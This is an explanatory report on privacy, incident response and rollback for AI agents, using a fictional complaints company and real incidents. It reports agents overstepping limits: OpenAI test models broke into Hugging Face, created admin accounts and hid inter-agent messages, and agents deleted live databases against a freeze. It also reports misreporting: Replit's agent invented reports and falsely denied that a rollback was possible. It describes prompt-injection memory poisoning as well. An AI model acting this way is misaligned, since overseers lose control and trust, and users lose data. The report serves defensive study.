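Suppose the company uses one language-model service for complaints, deliveries and staff travel. If the service logs its prompts, the log will contain a customer's job loss, a neighbour's name and an employee's hotel bookings. No single department holds all of this. The AEPD warns that such a service collects data from every activity, including data about people who have nothing to do with the task. A leak would do more harm, and someone could use the log to build detailed profiles, especially if another company runs the service.

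Separating the agent's memory by purpose does not solve this, because the prompts come together again in the service's log.

### Moving the content out of the shared log

The AEPD recommends a selective "no log" policy. In the complaints company, it would work like this:

1. The model service records only where each request came from and what type it was. It does not store the prompt or the answer.
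2. The company's own software writes the full record, in a separate log for each activity.
3. The company restricts who can read each log and replaces employees' names with codes. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list insiders with access to logs as a type of attacker and recommend separating duties, so the team that runs the agent should not also manage its logs.
4. The company sets a deletion date for each category of record.

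The GDPR gives no fixed periods. A reasonable plan might be:

| Record | Who can read it | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and type of each request to the model service | Technicians | 30 days |
| Full text of a complaint, including prompts and replies | Complaints supervisor, investigators | 90 days after the case closes |
| Outline: times, tools, record numbers, amounts, versions | Auditor, investigators | Two years |
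| Payments | Accounts department | As long as tax law requires |

A separate log for credit decisions would probably need a longer period once the AI Act's six-month minimum applies.

The policy has two drawbacks. If another company runs the model service, the complaints company has to rely on a contract, since it can't easily check that the service stores nothing. The service also can't detect when the same hostile text arrives through both complaints and deliveries.

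### An incident discovered after deletion

Suppose the agent put one customer's address in a reply to another on 14 January, and the first customer finds out in June. By then the company has deleted the full text of the case. The remaining outline shows that the agent opened the wrong customer's record and sent an email two minutes later, but not what the email contained.

The company can ask the recipient for a copy and search the outline for other cases in which the agent opened an unrelated customer's record. If it finds 34 cases in the past year and still has the text of nine, it can check those nine for disclosures. For the other 25, it knows only whose data the agent may have disclosed.

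Under this policy, the company can find the possible victims but can't determine what happened to them. Keeping all text for a year would have solved this, but at 200 complaints a day, the company would be storing about 73,000 complaints to check 25.

A cheaper solution is to check the text before deleting it and keep only the result. For example, software could check every outgoing email for another customer's address. The company could also keep the text for longer whenever the agent opens an unrelated record, and suspend deletion as soon as anyone suspects an incident. These measures work only for problems that somebody anticipated. The AEPD itself says that organisations need logs to analyse incidents and attacks, so a very short retention period is not necessarily the most protective.

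### Access, correction and erasure

The AEPD expects organisations to design both memory and logs so that people can exercise their rights over them, though exercising those rights has different results for memory than for logs.

| Right | Working memory | Logs |
|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | The notes about the customer, including the agent's conclusions | The entries about the customer, with the date and purpose of each consultation |
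| Correction (Article 16) | Replace the false note | Usually add a correction and keep the original entry |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Delete the note when the purpose ends | Delete the entry unless a legal duty or claim still requires it |

To answer an access request, the company has to search the data stores themselves, because a screen that lists what an assistant "remembers" may be incomplete. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) gave five commercial assistants personal details about fictional users. After they deleted the chat history but left the memory in place, ChatGPT's memory page showed about 40% of the details, while asking about each detail separately drew out about 71%. Claude showed no such gap in the same test.

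The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered access to logs in a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S. A man who had been both an employee and a customer learned that other staff had looked at his customer data in late 2013. He asked who had done so, when and why, and the bank refused to name them. The court decided that people have a right to know the dates and purposes of such lookups but, in principle, not which employees made them, according to Mondaq's *EU Court of Justice on the Right of Access for Data Subjects*. Bird & Bird's *CJEU subject access case* notes that log data is also personal data about the staff who looked at the customer's data.

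The company would therefore have to tell the customer with the broken lamp that its agent opened their record on 3 June to decide on a refund. It would not normally have to disclose that clerk 12 approved the refund. The company can give this answer only if its log records the purpose of each consultation.

Correction is harder in a log because a false statement can be part of a true record. Suppose the agent wrote "unreliable" about a customer in May and the company now accepts that this was wrong. It should remove the note from memory. The log entry, however, accurately records what the agent wrote, and overwriting it would hide the reason for any decision based on it. The company can add a correction that appears whenever somebody opens the entry. Guidelines on blockchains by the EDPB (2026), the board of European data protection regulators, accept a later entry that cancels an earlier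 one in some cases, but say that other cases require erasure. (A blockchain is a hash-chained record with copies on many computers.)

### Deleting, ignoring and removing inferences

Suppose the customer asks the company to forget that they lost their job. This could mean several things in practice.

If an employee told the agent to ignore the note, the note would stay in the store and the software could still send it to the model. The AEPD points out that such an instruction is different from switching memory off.

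If the company deletes the note, the agent can no longer retrieve it. But the agent may already have used the note to write the entry "Instalments refused, credit risk", which would remain.

To remove the inference too, the company needs a record of which entries came from the note. A summary may combine notes about several customers, so deleting it would also destroy other people's information. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) therefore calls for deletion that tracks which entries depend on which notes. Instead of deleting the summary, software can rebuild it from the remaining notes.

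Navaie proposes a deletion cascade that also covers transcripts, search indexes, temporary copies and partner companies' tools. The customer gets a receipt only after every system has confirmed the deletion. Backups are difficult to edit, so the software erases the data from them later, including when somebody restores one.

Even then, an agent can recover erased information through searches, databases or stored links, as *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) warns. If the original email is still in the complaints mailbox, the agent can read it and write the same note again.

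### Tests of deletion

Published tests suggest that asking an agent to forget something rarely works. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang et al., 2026) tested six memory systems, and models that received the whole conversation, on 135 such requests in long fictional conversations. A request counted as successful only if the fact stayed hidden under several kinds of questioning, unrelated memories survived and the system could still learn similar facts. No system fulfilled more than 1.5% of the requests.

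That standard is strict, but on direct questions the systems still treated the fact as forgotten only 7% to 54% of the time. One simple system could not delete memories and stored the request to forget as another memory. Another deleted facts that nobody had asked it to remove, such as the user's street address.

Deleting the original record through software may not erase the information in it if a summary survives. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) stored a secret code in a small model's memory, let the software copy it into a summary, and then deleted the original message. A single question still recovered the code in about two thirds of cases. The code never appeared in matching tests where the memory had never contained it.

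Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* and recovered codes from summaries in about 20% of cases. The rate was probably lower because their summaries kept only key facts and often left the code out, whereas Saleh and colleagues' summaries copied the text word for word. Deleting the original did not measurably change what the summaries revealed.

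In both studies, recovery fell to zero when the software also dealt with the summaries, which is good evidence for tracking where each entry came from. But the researchers knew everywhere the code could be, and a code is easier to find than a remark about someone's life. *MemCut* (2026) tested secrets that other parts of a conversation also hinted at. After deletion of the disclosure and ten further messages, a model could still work out 39% to 76% of the secrets from what remained. For example, a customer's job loss might be obvious from later messages about benefits and interviews.

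Jarin and colleagues tested the deletion controls in commercial AI assistants. They deleted all chats and memories, waited 48 hours and questioned the assistants again. The average share of answers that still contained a deleted detail ranged from 2% for Claude to 18% for ChatGPT. The study used only two fictional people and free accounts, and a longer wait might have lowered the figures. The researchers chose unusual details to make guessing difficult, but lucky guesses may explain part of the result because some details, such as relationship status, have few possible values.

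Such tests can show that deletion failed, but passing one doesn't prove that the data is gone. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, cites work showing that a dishonest provider can keep data and still pass a check. The complaints company can at least delete entries with a database command instead of a chat message, then test its own system with fictional customers.

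### Erasing one person from a hash-chained log

If a company removes a customer's record from a hash chain, the next stored hash no longer matches, and an auditor can't tell a lawful erasure from tampering. The EDPB's guidelines on blockchains apply to a company's own log only by analogy. But the board does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse, and that excuse is even weaker for a company that controls its whole log.

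One solution is to keep personal content outside the chain. The software stores the customer's text, m, in an ordinary database with a secret random key, k, for that customer. It calculates the hash t = H(k, m) and puts only t in the chain. An auditor with the text and key can recalculate t to check that nobody has changed the text. To erase the customer, the company deletes m and k. The chain remains intact because t stays in it, but nobody should be able to link t to the customer.

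Without a key, anyone could recover a four-digit order number from its hash by hashing all 10,000 possibilities and finding the match. The EDPB still treats a keyed hash as personal data while the key exists. Other fields can also identify the customer, which is the main objection to this method. The time and amount of a payment may be enough for somebody with access to bank records, so those details also belong outside the chain. After the erasure, the company also can't prove what the agent did in that case.

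The company could instead put the encrypted text in the chain and destroy the customer's key on request. This makes every copy of the text unreadable at once, including those in backups. But the encrypted text still exists, and anyone who copied the key or breaks the encryption years later could read it. The EDPB advises against storing encrypted personal data on a blockchain. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* criticises the board for not explaining further when encryption or hashing makes data anonymous. Future decryption is less of a risk for a log that the company deletes after two years than for a permanent blockchain.

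The company may also be able to refuse the request. Article 17 allows it to keep data that it needs for a legal duty or a legal claim. The EDPB gives the example of EU money-laundering rules, which require identification and transaction data to be kept for at least five years after a business relationship ends. Such an exception covers only the data the law requires, and only for that period. It might justify keeping a payment record but not the customer's remark about losing their job. When the period ends, the company still has to remove the data from the chain.

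For the complaints log, keeping content outside the chain is probably best, with a legal exception for payment records. The company could also start a new chain each month and delete each chain when its retention period ends. Each individual erasure needs an entry with the date and a code for the employee responsible, but not the customer's name. Without this entry, an employee could delete the evidence of a mistake and pass the deletion off as a customer's request.

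## Containing an agent incident and finding out what happened

A company whose agent is emailing customers' addresses to strangers has to stop the emails before it can investigate them properly. Security staff call this containment, or preventing an incident from spreading. The US standards agency NIST distinguishes containment from eradication and recovery in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), also known as SP 800-61 Revision 3. Eradication removes whatever would let the problem return, such as malware or a stolen account. Recovery returns the systems to normal use.

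An incident can occur without an attacker, since NIST's definition includes violations of an organisation's own security or acceptable-use policies. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), describes an AI assistant whose user wanted places in gym classes. The assistant booked classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval.

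### Four ways to cut off an agent

Suppose a hostile email gets the complaints agent to look up other customers and put their addresses in its replies. The agent saves the email's instruction in long-term memory as note 31 and passes it to the company's payment agent in a message. A scheduled task also starts the complaints agent every hour to follow up on open cases. The company can cut the agent off in four ways, but each leaves something running.

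| Action | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the process | The run in progress | The hourly task starts a new run, and existing tokens still work |
| Revoke the credentials | Further access to databases, mail and payments | The agent can use data it has already read |
| Close the outward channels | Emails, payments and requests to websites | The agent can read records and write notes |
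| Isolate the memory | Later runs that would load note 31 | The current run already has the note in its input |

If an employee only stops the process at 09:20, the leak may resume at 10:00, when the scheduled task starts a new run and the agent reads note 31 again. Meanwhile, the payment agent keeps running with its own copy of the instruction.

Switching off an agent does not cancel its tokens, which are temporary passes that a service issues after a login. Changing the password does not always cancel them either. A token issued at 09:00 for 12 hours works until 21:00 unless the service revokes it. If the agent has already sent the token to an attacker, the attacker can keep reading records without the agent.

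The company therefore needs to know in advance which agents, tokens and scheduled tasks it has. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends keeping a trusted registry of agents and refusing access to any agent or key that is not in it. Six agencies from five countries wrote this guidance, which the US cyber security agency CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The company could then cut off an agent by removing its entry from the registry, as long as every service checks the registry before granting access.

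### The response sequence for the complaints agent

On a Monday morning, monitoring software finds that the complaints agent has opened 60 customers' records in ten minutes while working on one complaint. The company could respond in this order:

1. **Detect.** The employee on duty receives an alarm and confirms that the agent opened the records. One complaint cannot justify 60 records, so the employee can declare an incident without knowing the cause.
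2. **Preserve evidence.** The employee suspends the automatic deletion of logs and saves a copy of the agent's current input, memory and settings.
3. **Halt.** The employee pauses the complaints agent, its hourly task and the payment agent that received its messages.
4. **Revoke.** The company cancels the agents' tokens and replaces every password they could have read, including any in settings files.
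5. **Isolate.** The company blocks the agents' outgoing connections and lets only investigators open their memory.
6. **Establish scope.** Investigators search every store for note 31 and its copies. They list the runs that used it and the customers whose data the agents read or sent.
7. **Restore.** The company removes the hostile notes, fixes the weakness and tests the agents on fictional complaints. It lets them read and draft for a while before they can send anything.

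NIST calls estimating an incident's size one of the most challenging parts of the response. It advises checking other possible targets, as well as the known ones, for signs of compromise, because a superficial search can let the incident continue elsewhere. If investigators examined only the complaints agent, they would miss the payment agent's copy of the instruction. Criminals in India returned within days to organisations that had not fully repaired their systems.

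NIST also recommends checking backups before using them. If the hostile email arrived on Friday, Sunday's backup of the agent's memory contains note 31 too. Choosing which earlier state to restore is a separate problem, and legal deadlines for reporting the incident may start before the company has finished any of these steps.

Someone must have the authority to halt the agent. NIST says an organisation's policy should name the roles that may disconnect or shut down equipment. In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to keep an emergency shutdown capability so they can quickly "pull the plug", as CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports. Formal guidance will eventually replace this interim advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

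### Halting at once or keeping evidence

Stopping an agent can destroy evidence. The model's current input may exist only in temporary memory, and some companies run agents in environments that are deleted when a run ends. After an abrupt shutdown, investigators might know that the agent opened 60 records but not which text led it to do so.

Leaving the agent running to learn more is risky. If it opens a record every two seconds, it can read 900 in half an hour. NIST describes a similar choice with human intruders, whom organisations sometimes redirect to a closed-off system to watch what they do. It tells responders to consult their legal department first and warns that delaying containment can be dangerous, because the intruder may gain more access.

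The company can avoid most of the conflict between stopping the agent and preserving evidence by pausing the agent and copying its state before shutting it down. If the copy takes a few minutes, the employee handling the incident should first block outgoing email, payments and database access, which destroys no evidence. If shutting the agent down is the only way to stop the harm, the employee has to do so even if evidence is lost. An audit trail stored outside the agent makes this choice much easier because the most important records are already saved.

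Investigators should copy note 31 to a store that no agent can read, and then delete the original. Deleting it without keeping a copy would protect the next customer but remove the best clue to where the instruction came from.

NIST recommends preserving the integrity and origin of incident data and recording what the responders do. Without that record, nobody can later tell whether the agent or an investigator changed a file. The same privacy rules apply to copies of the incident data as to the agent's logs.

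### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that halts or restricts an agent when a measurement passes a limit. ASD and its partner agencies recommend rules that restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

A step limit ends a run after a set number of steps, such as 40. It stops an agent that keeps retrying a failed task but protects poorly against leaks, because a single email can disclose a whole customer file. A bulk-access alarm counts the records an agent opens. The complaints company receives about 25 complaints an hour in an eight-hour day, so it might set the alarm to halt an agent that opens more than 50 customers' records in an hour. An agent opening one record every two seconds would reach that limit in 100 seconds.

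False alarms are the main drawback. Suppose the company sets a stricter limit for each complaint, and it sets off a false alarm for 1% of them. With 200 complaints a day, that is two a day, or 730 a year. If the company has two real incidents a year and the alarm catches both, only two of 732 alarms are real, and employees will probably start dismissing the alarms. A faulty batch of lamps could also triple the number of complaints and set off the hourly alarm even though the agent is working correctly.

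A higher limit causes fewer false alarms but lets a patient attacker extract more data without triggering an alert. An agent that leaks one address an hour would never reach the limit of 50. NIST advises organisations to adjust their monitoring until both false alarms and missed incidents fall to acceptable levels, which leaves each organisation to decide what it can accept.

The company can make false alarms less disruptive by starting with a mild response. ASD's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) recommends automated responses that are pre-approved, reversible and narrow in scope. For example, the software could block further customer lookups for one complaint after the sixth record, and halt the whole agent only at the hourly limit. The agent would then continue with other cases while an employee checks the blocked one.

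Halting an agent partway through a task can do harm even when the halt is justified. The agent may make the same payment twice after a restart. It may also have cancelled a customer's replacement lamp but not yet sent the refund, leaving the customer with neither.

The software should normally let a payment already under way finish, then stop before the next step and put the case on a list for an employee. But it should not let an agent finish exporting the customer database, so the company needs a separate rule for each tool.

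A long halt also means more work for people. If clerks spend ten minutes on each of 200 complaints a day, the work takes more than 33 hours a day, which is over four full-time jobs. A company that no longer employs enough clerks may be reluctant to stop its agent even when it should.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, had to respond to an agent that it did not run and could not simply switch off. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of the company's live infrastructure and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

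The company detected the intrusion with software that uses a language model to sort security signals. Several signals together revealed the problem. According to SANS, a security training organisation, each early sign was too weak on its own to be escalated.

The agent reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials for the company's services. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, but was still checking whether the incident affected customers' data. Its later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), lists five customer datasets, apparently connected with cybersecurity tests, and some records about search queries. This conflicts with SANS's summary that the agent had taken no user data. A company may therefore underestimate an incident's scope in its first account, even when it responds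 quickly.

To remove the agent, Hugging Face fixed the weakness that had let it in and rebuilt the compromised machines. It revoked and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. This may mean a little unnecessary work, but it reduces the risk of missing a stolen credential that can let the intruder back in.

SANS reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because responders could not tell scattered test code from malware designed to hide itself. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists replaceable machines and the mass replacement of credentials among the measures that worked. SANS's summary does not independently confirm this, because its author also co-wrote the post-mortem.

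### Analysing 17,000 events

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 logged events to examine. At one minute per event, one person would need about 283 hours, or seven working weeks. The company had language-model agents reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from misleading activity. It says this took hours rather than the usual days.

The later timeline covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or more than 160 an hour. During the response, Hugging Face recovered some of the agent's logs from an outside system the agent had used and matched them with its own records. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's explanation that the successful path was hidden among thousands of failed attempts. A language model can misread these logs too, so investigators should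 check important conclusions against the original entries.

Hugging Face first tried leading models through their providers' online services, but safety filters blocked the requests. The logs contained real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for others to run on their own computers. The switch also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company. Hugging Face recommends testing such a model before an incident, but it does not see the case as an argument against safety filters.

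Another solution is to arrange special access with a provider in advance. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme for trusted security teams. But Hugging Face would still be sending its logs to an outside service, so its data would cross another boundary during an incident.

### OpenAI's own response

Hugging Face did not know at first whose agent it was. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the cybersecurity abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. It believes the models were looking for the test's solutions.

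OpenAI explains in a later technical report how the two companies made the connection. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

The same report describes earlier warnings. On 27 June, an alarm led responders to unusual activity in the test environment, but the staff on duty advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. It took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

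Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had again reached the internet and found a new way to leave messages for one another. The leaders of the response had not understood how important the earlier messages were.

OpenAI's measures from 20 July onwards were much broader and covered all four parts of containment.

| Part | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Processes | Shut down six program environments that the models had created, and blocked the test from running |
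| Credentials | Removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created |
| Outward channels | Initially denied all outgoing network access to programs in the research environment |
| Shared memory | Disabled 311 stores that the agents had used for messages |

Finding everything that had to stop still took time. Staff had reported by 23 July that all work involving the family of internal models was shut down, but they then found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

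OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after a severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, the test continued despite the uncertainty. The complaints agent could read 900 records in 30 minutes, so the company would need a circuit breaker to restrict it while an employee investigates. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is weaker evidence than a test on an unfamiliar incident, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after learning what had happened.

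### How ready other organisations are

Hugging Face was probably better prepared than most companies, because it already used language models to monitor its systems and its staff could run a large model themselves during an emergency. Even so, its later improvements included making sure that a serious alarm reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. A retailer with no security staff at weekends might have learned of a similar intrusion from somebody else, as the Indian organisations in CERT-In's evaluation cases did.

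An organisation that monitors its own agents can respond faster. On 28 July, monitoring at AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, flagged data leaving a test system. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a public software project. AISI declared an incident, stopped all related tests and disabled internal access. These published cases are too few to show how ready organisations are in general, and most involve organisations that work on AI or security.

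The complaints company has an easier task in some ways, because it can switch off its own agent and has far fewer events to examine. It can also hire outside responders. NIST recommends a contract that clearly states what they may do, such as deactivating a service immediately.

SANS recommends decoys, which are cheap enough for a small company. The company could add a fictional customer to its database and set an alarm for any attempt to open that record. Since no real complaint concerns this customer, false alarms should be rare.

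The joint guidance from ASD and its partners also advises organisations to test their response procedures. The complaints company could hold a drill on a Saturday night with fictional data and measure how long an employee takes to halt the agent. An hour later, the employee should check whether the old tokens still work, whether the scheduled task has restarted the agent, and whether the payment agent still has a copy of the planted note.

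## What can be rolled back after an agent fails

After the company halts the complaints agent and cuts off its access, it still has to deal with what the agent already did. The agent may have written a false note, issued an excessive refund and emailed the wrong person, and each of these needs a different remedy.

- **Rollback** returns a system to an earlier recorded state. The company restores yesterday's version of the agent's notes, which does not contain the false one.
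- A **compensating action** is a new action that offsets an earlier one. The company collects the excess €270 from the customer, whose bank statement still shows both payments.
- **Repair** means rebuilding by hand what the other two cannot restore. Clerks read old emails to reconstruct a deleted list of open complaints.

### Sorting the agent's actions

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course during a task, defines an action as reversible if another action restores exactly the state that existed before. It also has a class for actions that change nothing outside the agent and therefore never need a rollback. An edit is reversible if the earlier version was saved. A refund is only compensable, because recovering the money requires the customer to cooperate or at least still have it. A message that a stranger has read is irreversible.

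The eight steps of the complaints agent fall into these classes:

| Steps | Class | Remedy afterwards | Check beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4: read the email, orders and notes | Changes nothing | None needed | Limit access to what the case requires |
| 2, 5: send data to the model service | Irreversible | Ask the provider to delete its copy | Decide in advance what the service may receive |
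| 6: refund the customer | Compensable | Ask for the money back | Approval above a set amount |
| 7: email the customer | Irreversible once read | Send a correction and ask the recipient to delete the email | Approval, or a fixed text and recipient |
| 8: save a note | Reversible if the store keeps versions | Restore the earlier version | Hold the note until a clerk closes the case |

The AEPD recommends human approval before irreversible actions such as permanent deletion, sending communications and making payments. For the complaints agent, the best place for approval is between steps 5 and 6, when no money has moved and the customer has received nothing. A clerk can then approve the refund and the reply together.

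Steps 2 and 5 are already over by then, and no clerk could approve all 400 such transfers a day, two for each of 200 complaints. The company has to decide beforehand which data to permit and have software enforce that decision.

These classes do not measure harm. A mistaken refund for the lamp costs the company at most €40, but a reply that gives a customer's new address to a violent former partner could put that customer in danger. If clerks have little time, they should check emails containing personal data before small refunds.

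*POLAR* (2026) describes software that works out the recovery steps for an action before the agent takes it, and shows them to the person who approves the action. A clerk approving a refund might see "ask the customer to repay €40". For an email, the clerk would see that there are no recovery steps, which is a good reason to read the email more carefully.

### Why a disclosure cannot be rolled back

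A company can't undo an email that someone has read, because even removing every copy wouldn't make the reader forget it. Deleting the message from the company's own mailbox only destroys evidence. The company can ask the recipient to delete the message, but it can't verify that the recipient has deleted it or kept its contents private.

How well the company can compensate for a leak depends on what information the agent leaked. The company can replace a password so that the stolen copy won't work for future logins, and a bank can issue a new card number. But it's unreasonable to expect a customer to move because their address leaked, and nobody can replace a medical history.

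The company can make an email reversible for a short time by delaying it. If the software holds outgoing messages for ten minutes, a clerk can still cancel one, but only if the clerk or an automatic check notices the mistake in that time.

### Snapshots, version histories and staged changes

A snapshot is a copy of a whole system at one moment. It is simple to restore, but the company loses all data recorded after the snapshot was taken. At 25 complaints an hour, going back four hours would erase the work on about 100 complaints, most of them handled correctly.

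A version history keeps the earlier states of each item, so the company can restore one note without changing the rest. It first has to know which items the agent changed, and it can find this in the audit trail.

Staged changes take effect only when a person or program commits them. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies an agent's file changes to a separate working view and holds its messages in an outbox. At the end of the task, the system checks the changes and messages together, then either commits the changes and releases the messages or discards both.

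Checking the whole task can reveal a problem that no single step shows. In one of the paper's examples, an agent investigating a fault reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Reading logs and notifying colleagues are both normal, but together they could leak the key.

Staging doesn't suit every action. If the agent needs a carrier's confirmation number to continue, it can't leave the booking in an outbox until the end.

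### Sagas

For tasks like this, developers can use the saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced for databases in 1987. A saga splits a long transaction into smaller ones that take effect separately (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026, *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*). Each smaller transaction has a compensating action, and if a later step fails, the software runs these actions for the completed steps, normally in reverse order.

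Suppose the customer wants to exchange the €40 lamp for one that costs €55.

| Step | Action | Compensating action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve the new lamp | Release it | Completed |
| 2 | Charge the €15 difference | Refund €15 | Completed |
| 3 | Book the carrier | Cancel the booking | Fails: the carrier does not serve the address |
| 4 | Email the delivery date | None | Never starts |

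The software refunds the €15 and then releases the lamp. The email is the last step of the agent's task because it has no compensating action. If the agent had sent it first, the customer would now be expecting a delivery that nobody had booked.

Undoing an agent's action is harder when other people have since changed the same data. Suppose the shop had five of the new lamps available. The agent reserved one, and another customer then bought two, leaving two. Restoring the snapshot from before the task would wrongly set the stock to five. The compensating action adds one lamp to the current figure, which correctly gives three.

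But an employee may have seen the stock fall to two and ordered 20 more lamps, and releasing the reservation does not cancel that order. Perera and colleagues warn that when other agents have used data from a failed task, those agents' actions may no longer be valid. Their system reconstructs the order of an agent's actions from its log and compensates dependent steps first. It cannot do this for an employee's purchase that is missing from the log.

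### Returning everything to matching points

An agent's state includes both files and running programs. *DeltaBox* (2026), a system for saving and restoring agents' working environments, handles both because restoring only one leaves them inconsistent. A program may still hold data from a file that no longer exists, or rely on an older version of a file that has since changed.

Restoring data without also restoring the agent's conversation record causes a similar problem. Suppose the company restores its order database to 09:00, but the agent's record still contains "replacement ordered at 09:10". The agent may then tell the customer that a lamp is on its way. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) therefore separates statements about the abandoned attempt, which should be removed, from lessons worth keeping. For example, the record should no longer include the 09:10 order, but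 it should still note that the carrier doesn't serve the village. *AgentRewind* (2026) likewise restores the agent's input and environment together and keeps information from earlier attempts.

Some records must not be rolled back, including the audit trail and the count of used approvals, which Shah and Kathrotia store separately. A rollback also does not reverse effects outside the company's systems. If the agent paid a €40 refund at 09:05 and the company restores everything to 09:00, the restored system has no record of the payment and the agent may pay again. Before restarting the agent, the company has to compare the restored system with the payment provider's list and mark the refund as paid.

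### Deleted text that remains in a model's cache

Servers that run language models often keep a key-value cache, which stores intermediate calculations for text already processed to save time at the next step. If the application running the agent deletes a rejected step from its conversation record, the server may still hold the calculations based on that step.

Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment on this problem by Zhang and Yang (2026), *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, in which agents had to deliver a sensitive document to an approved recipient. An earlier step, which the application had rejected and deleted, named a different recipient. Zhang and Yang tested seven families of open-weight models in nine variations each, or 63 cases. They ran each final decision twice, once with the old cache and once with a cache rebuilt from the approved record. The new text was identical both times.

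The agent sent the document to the wrong recipient in 25 of the 63 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. Deleted text that only mentioned a recipient and contained no instruction still changed 7 of 21 decisions. Zhang and Yang also replaced the harmful words with the same number of neutral ones to rule out an effect of the cache's length, and all 25 errors disappeared.

Two models failed in all nine variations, three failed in none, and larger models were not consistently safer. The problem arises only if the application keeps a session's cache after rejecting a step. Caches that reuse only text present in the new request are not affected, and Zhang and Yang could not determine what commercial providers' hidden caches do.

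The experiment still contradicts the assumption in *Revisable by Design* that cutting text from an agent's context always rolls it back. If a provider does not reveal its cache, Shah and Kathrotia recommend resending the remaining conversation without the server's stored state. This takes longer but is necessary only after a rollback.

### The Replit and PocketOS deletions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software founders' community SaaStr, was testing an agent from Replit, whose service lets people build software by describing it. He was enthusiastic at first, but on 18 July he complained that the agent was inventing data and reports to hide faults, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

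The agent then deleted Lemkin's live database, although he had declared a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the database covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version. He later found that this was wrong, and wrote on 19 July that "the rollback did work".

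Replit's rollback can also return edits and the AI's conversation context to the same point as the database, according to a description quoted in The Stack. But it affects the whole development environment, so a user may lose good work along with the mistake.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation is probably the most useful change because it doesn't rely on the agent following an instruction, as Lemkin's freeze did. Lemkin reported another freeze violation on 20 July.

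If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding data that he could restore. A company should check its backups directly or ask whoever runs them.

In April 2026, however, the hosting provider itself was initially wrong about whether data could be recovered. PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, said the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's live database and backups with a single request. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. According to Tom's Hardware, the hosting company, Railway, first indicated it could not recover the data.

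TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes how PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand. Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's explanation. The agent had found a token with access to the whole account while working on an unrelated task. Customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used an older API that deleted data immediately. The backups also appeared to be gone, but Railway kept separate disaster copies elsewhere. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

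Recovery is not always complete. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes a case from July in which an agent mistook a live database for a test one and backups restored only part of the data. In November, by contrast, a law professor recovered a year of lecture notes from Dropbox after an agent deleted them (Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). News reports cannot show how often recovery succeeds, but these cases are a good reason to keep a copy that the agent's credentials cannot delete. Such a copy does not help if an agent sends the data to an outsider.

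### How well undo systems work

Few researchers have built ways to undo an agent's actions. The survey *Always-On Agents* found some kind of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, or about 6%. These include correcting stored facts, compensating for unfinished tasks and reversing external effects, which is the rarest kind.

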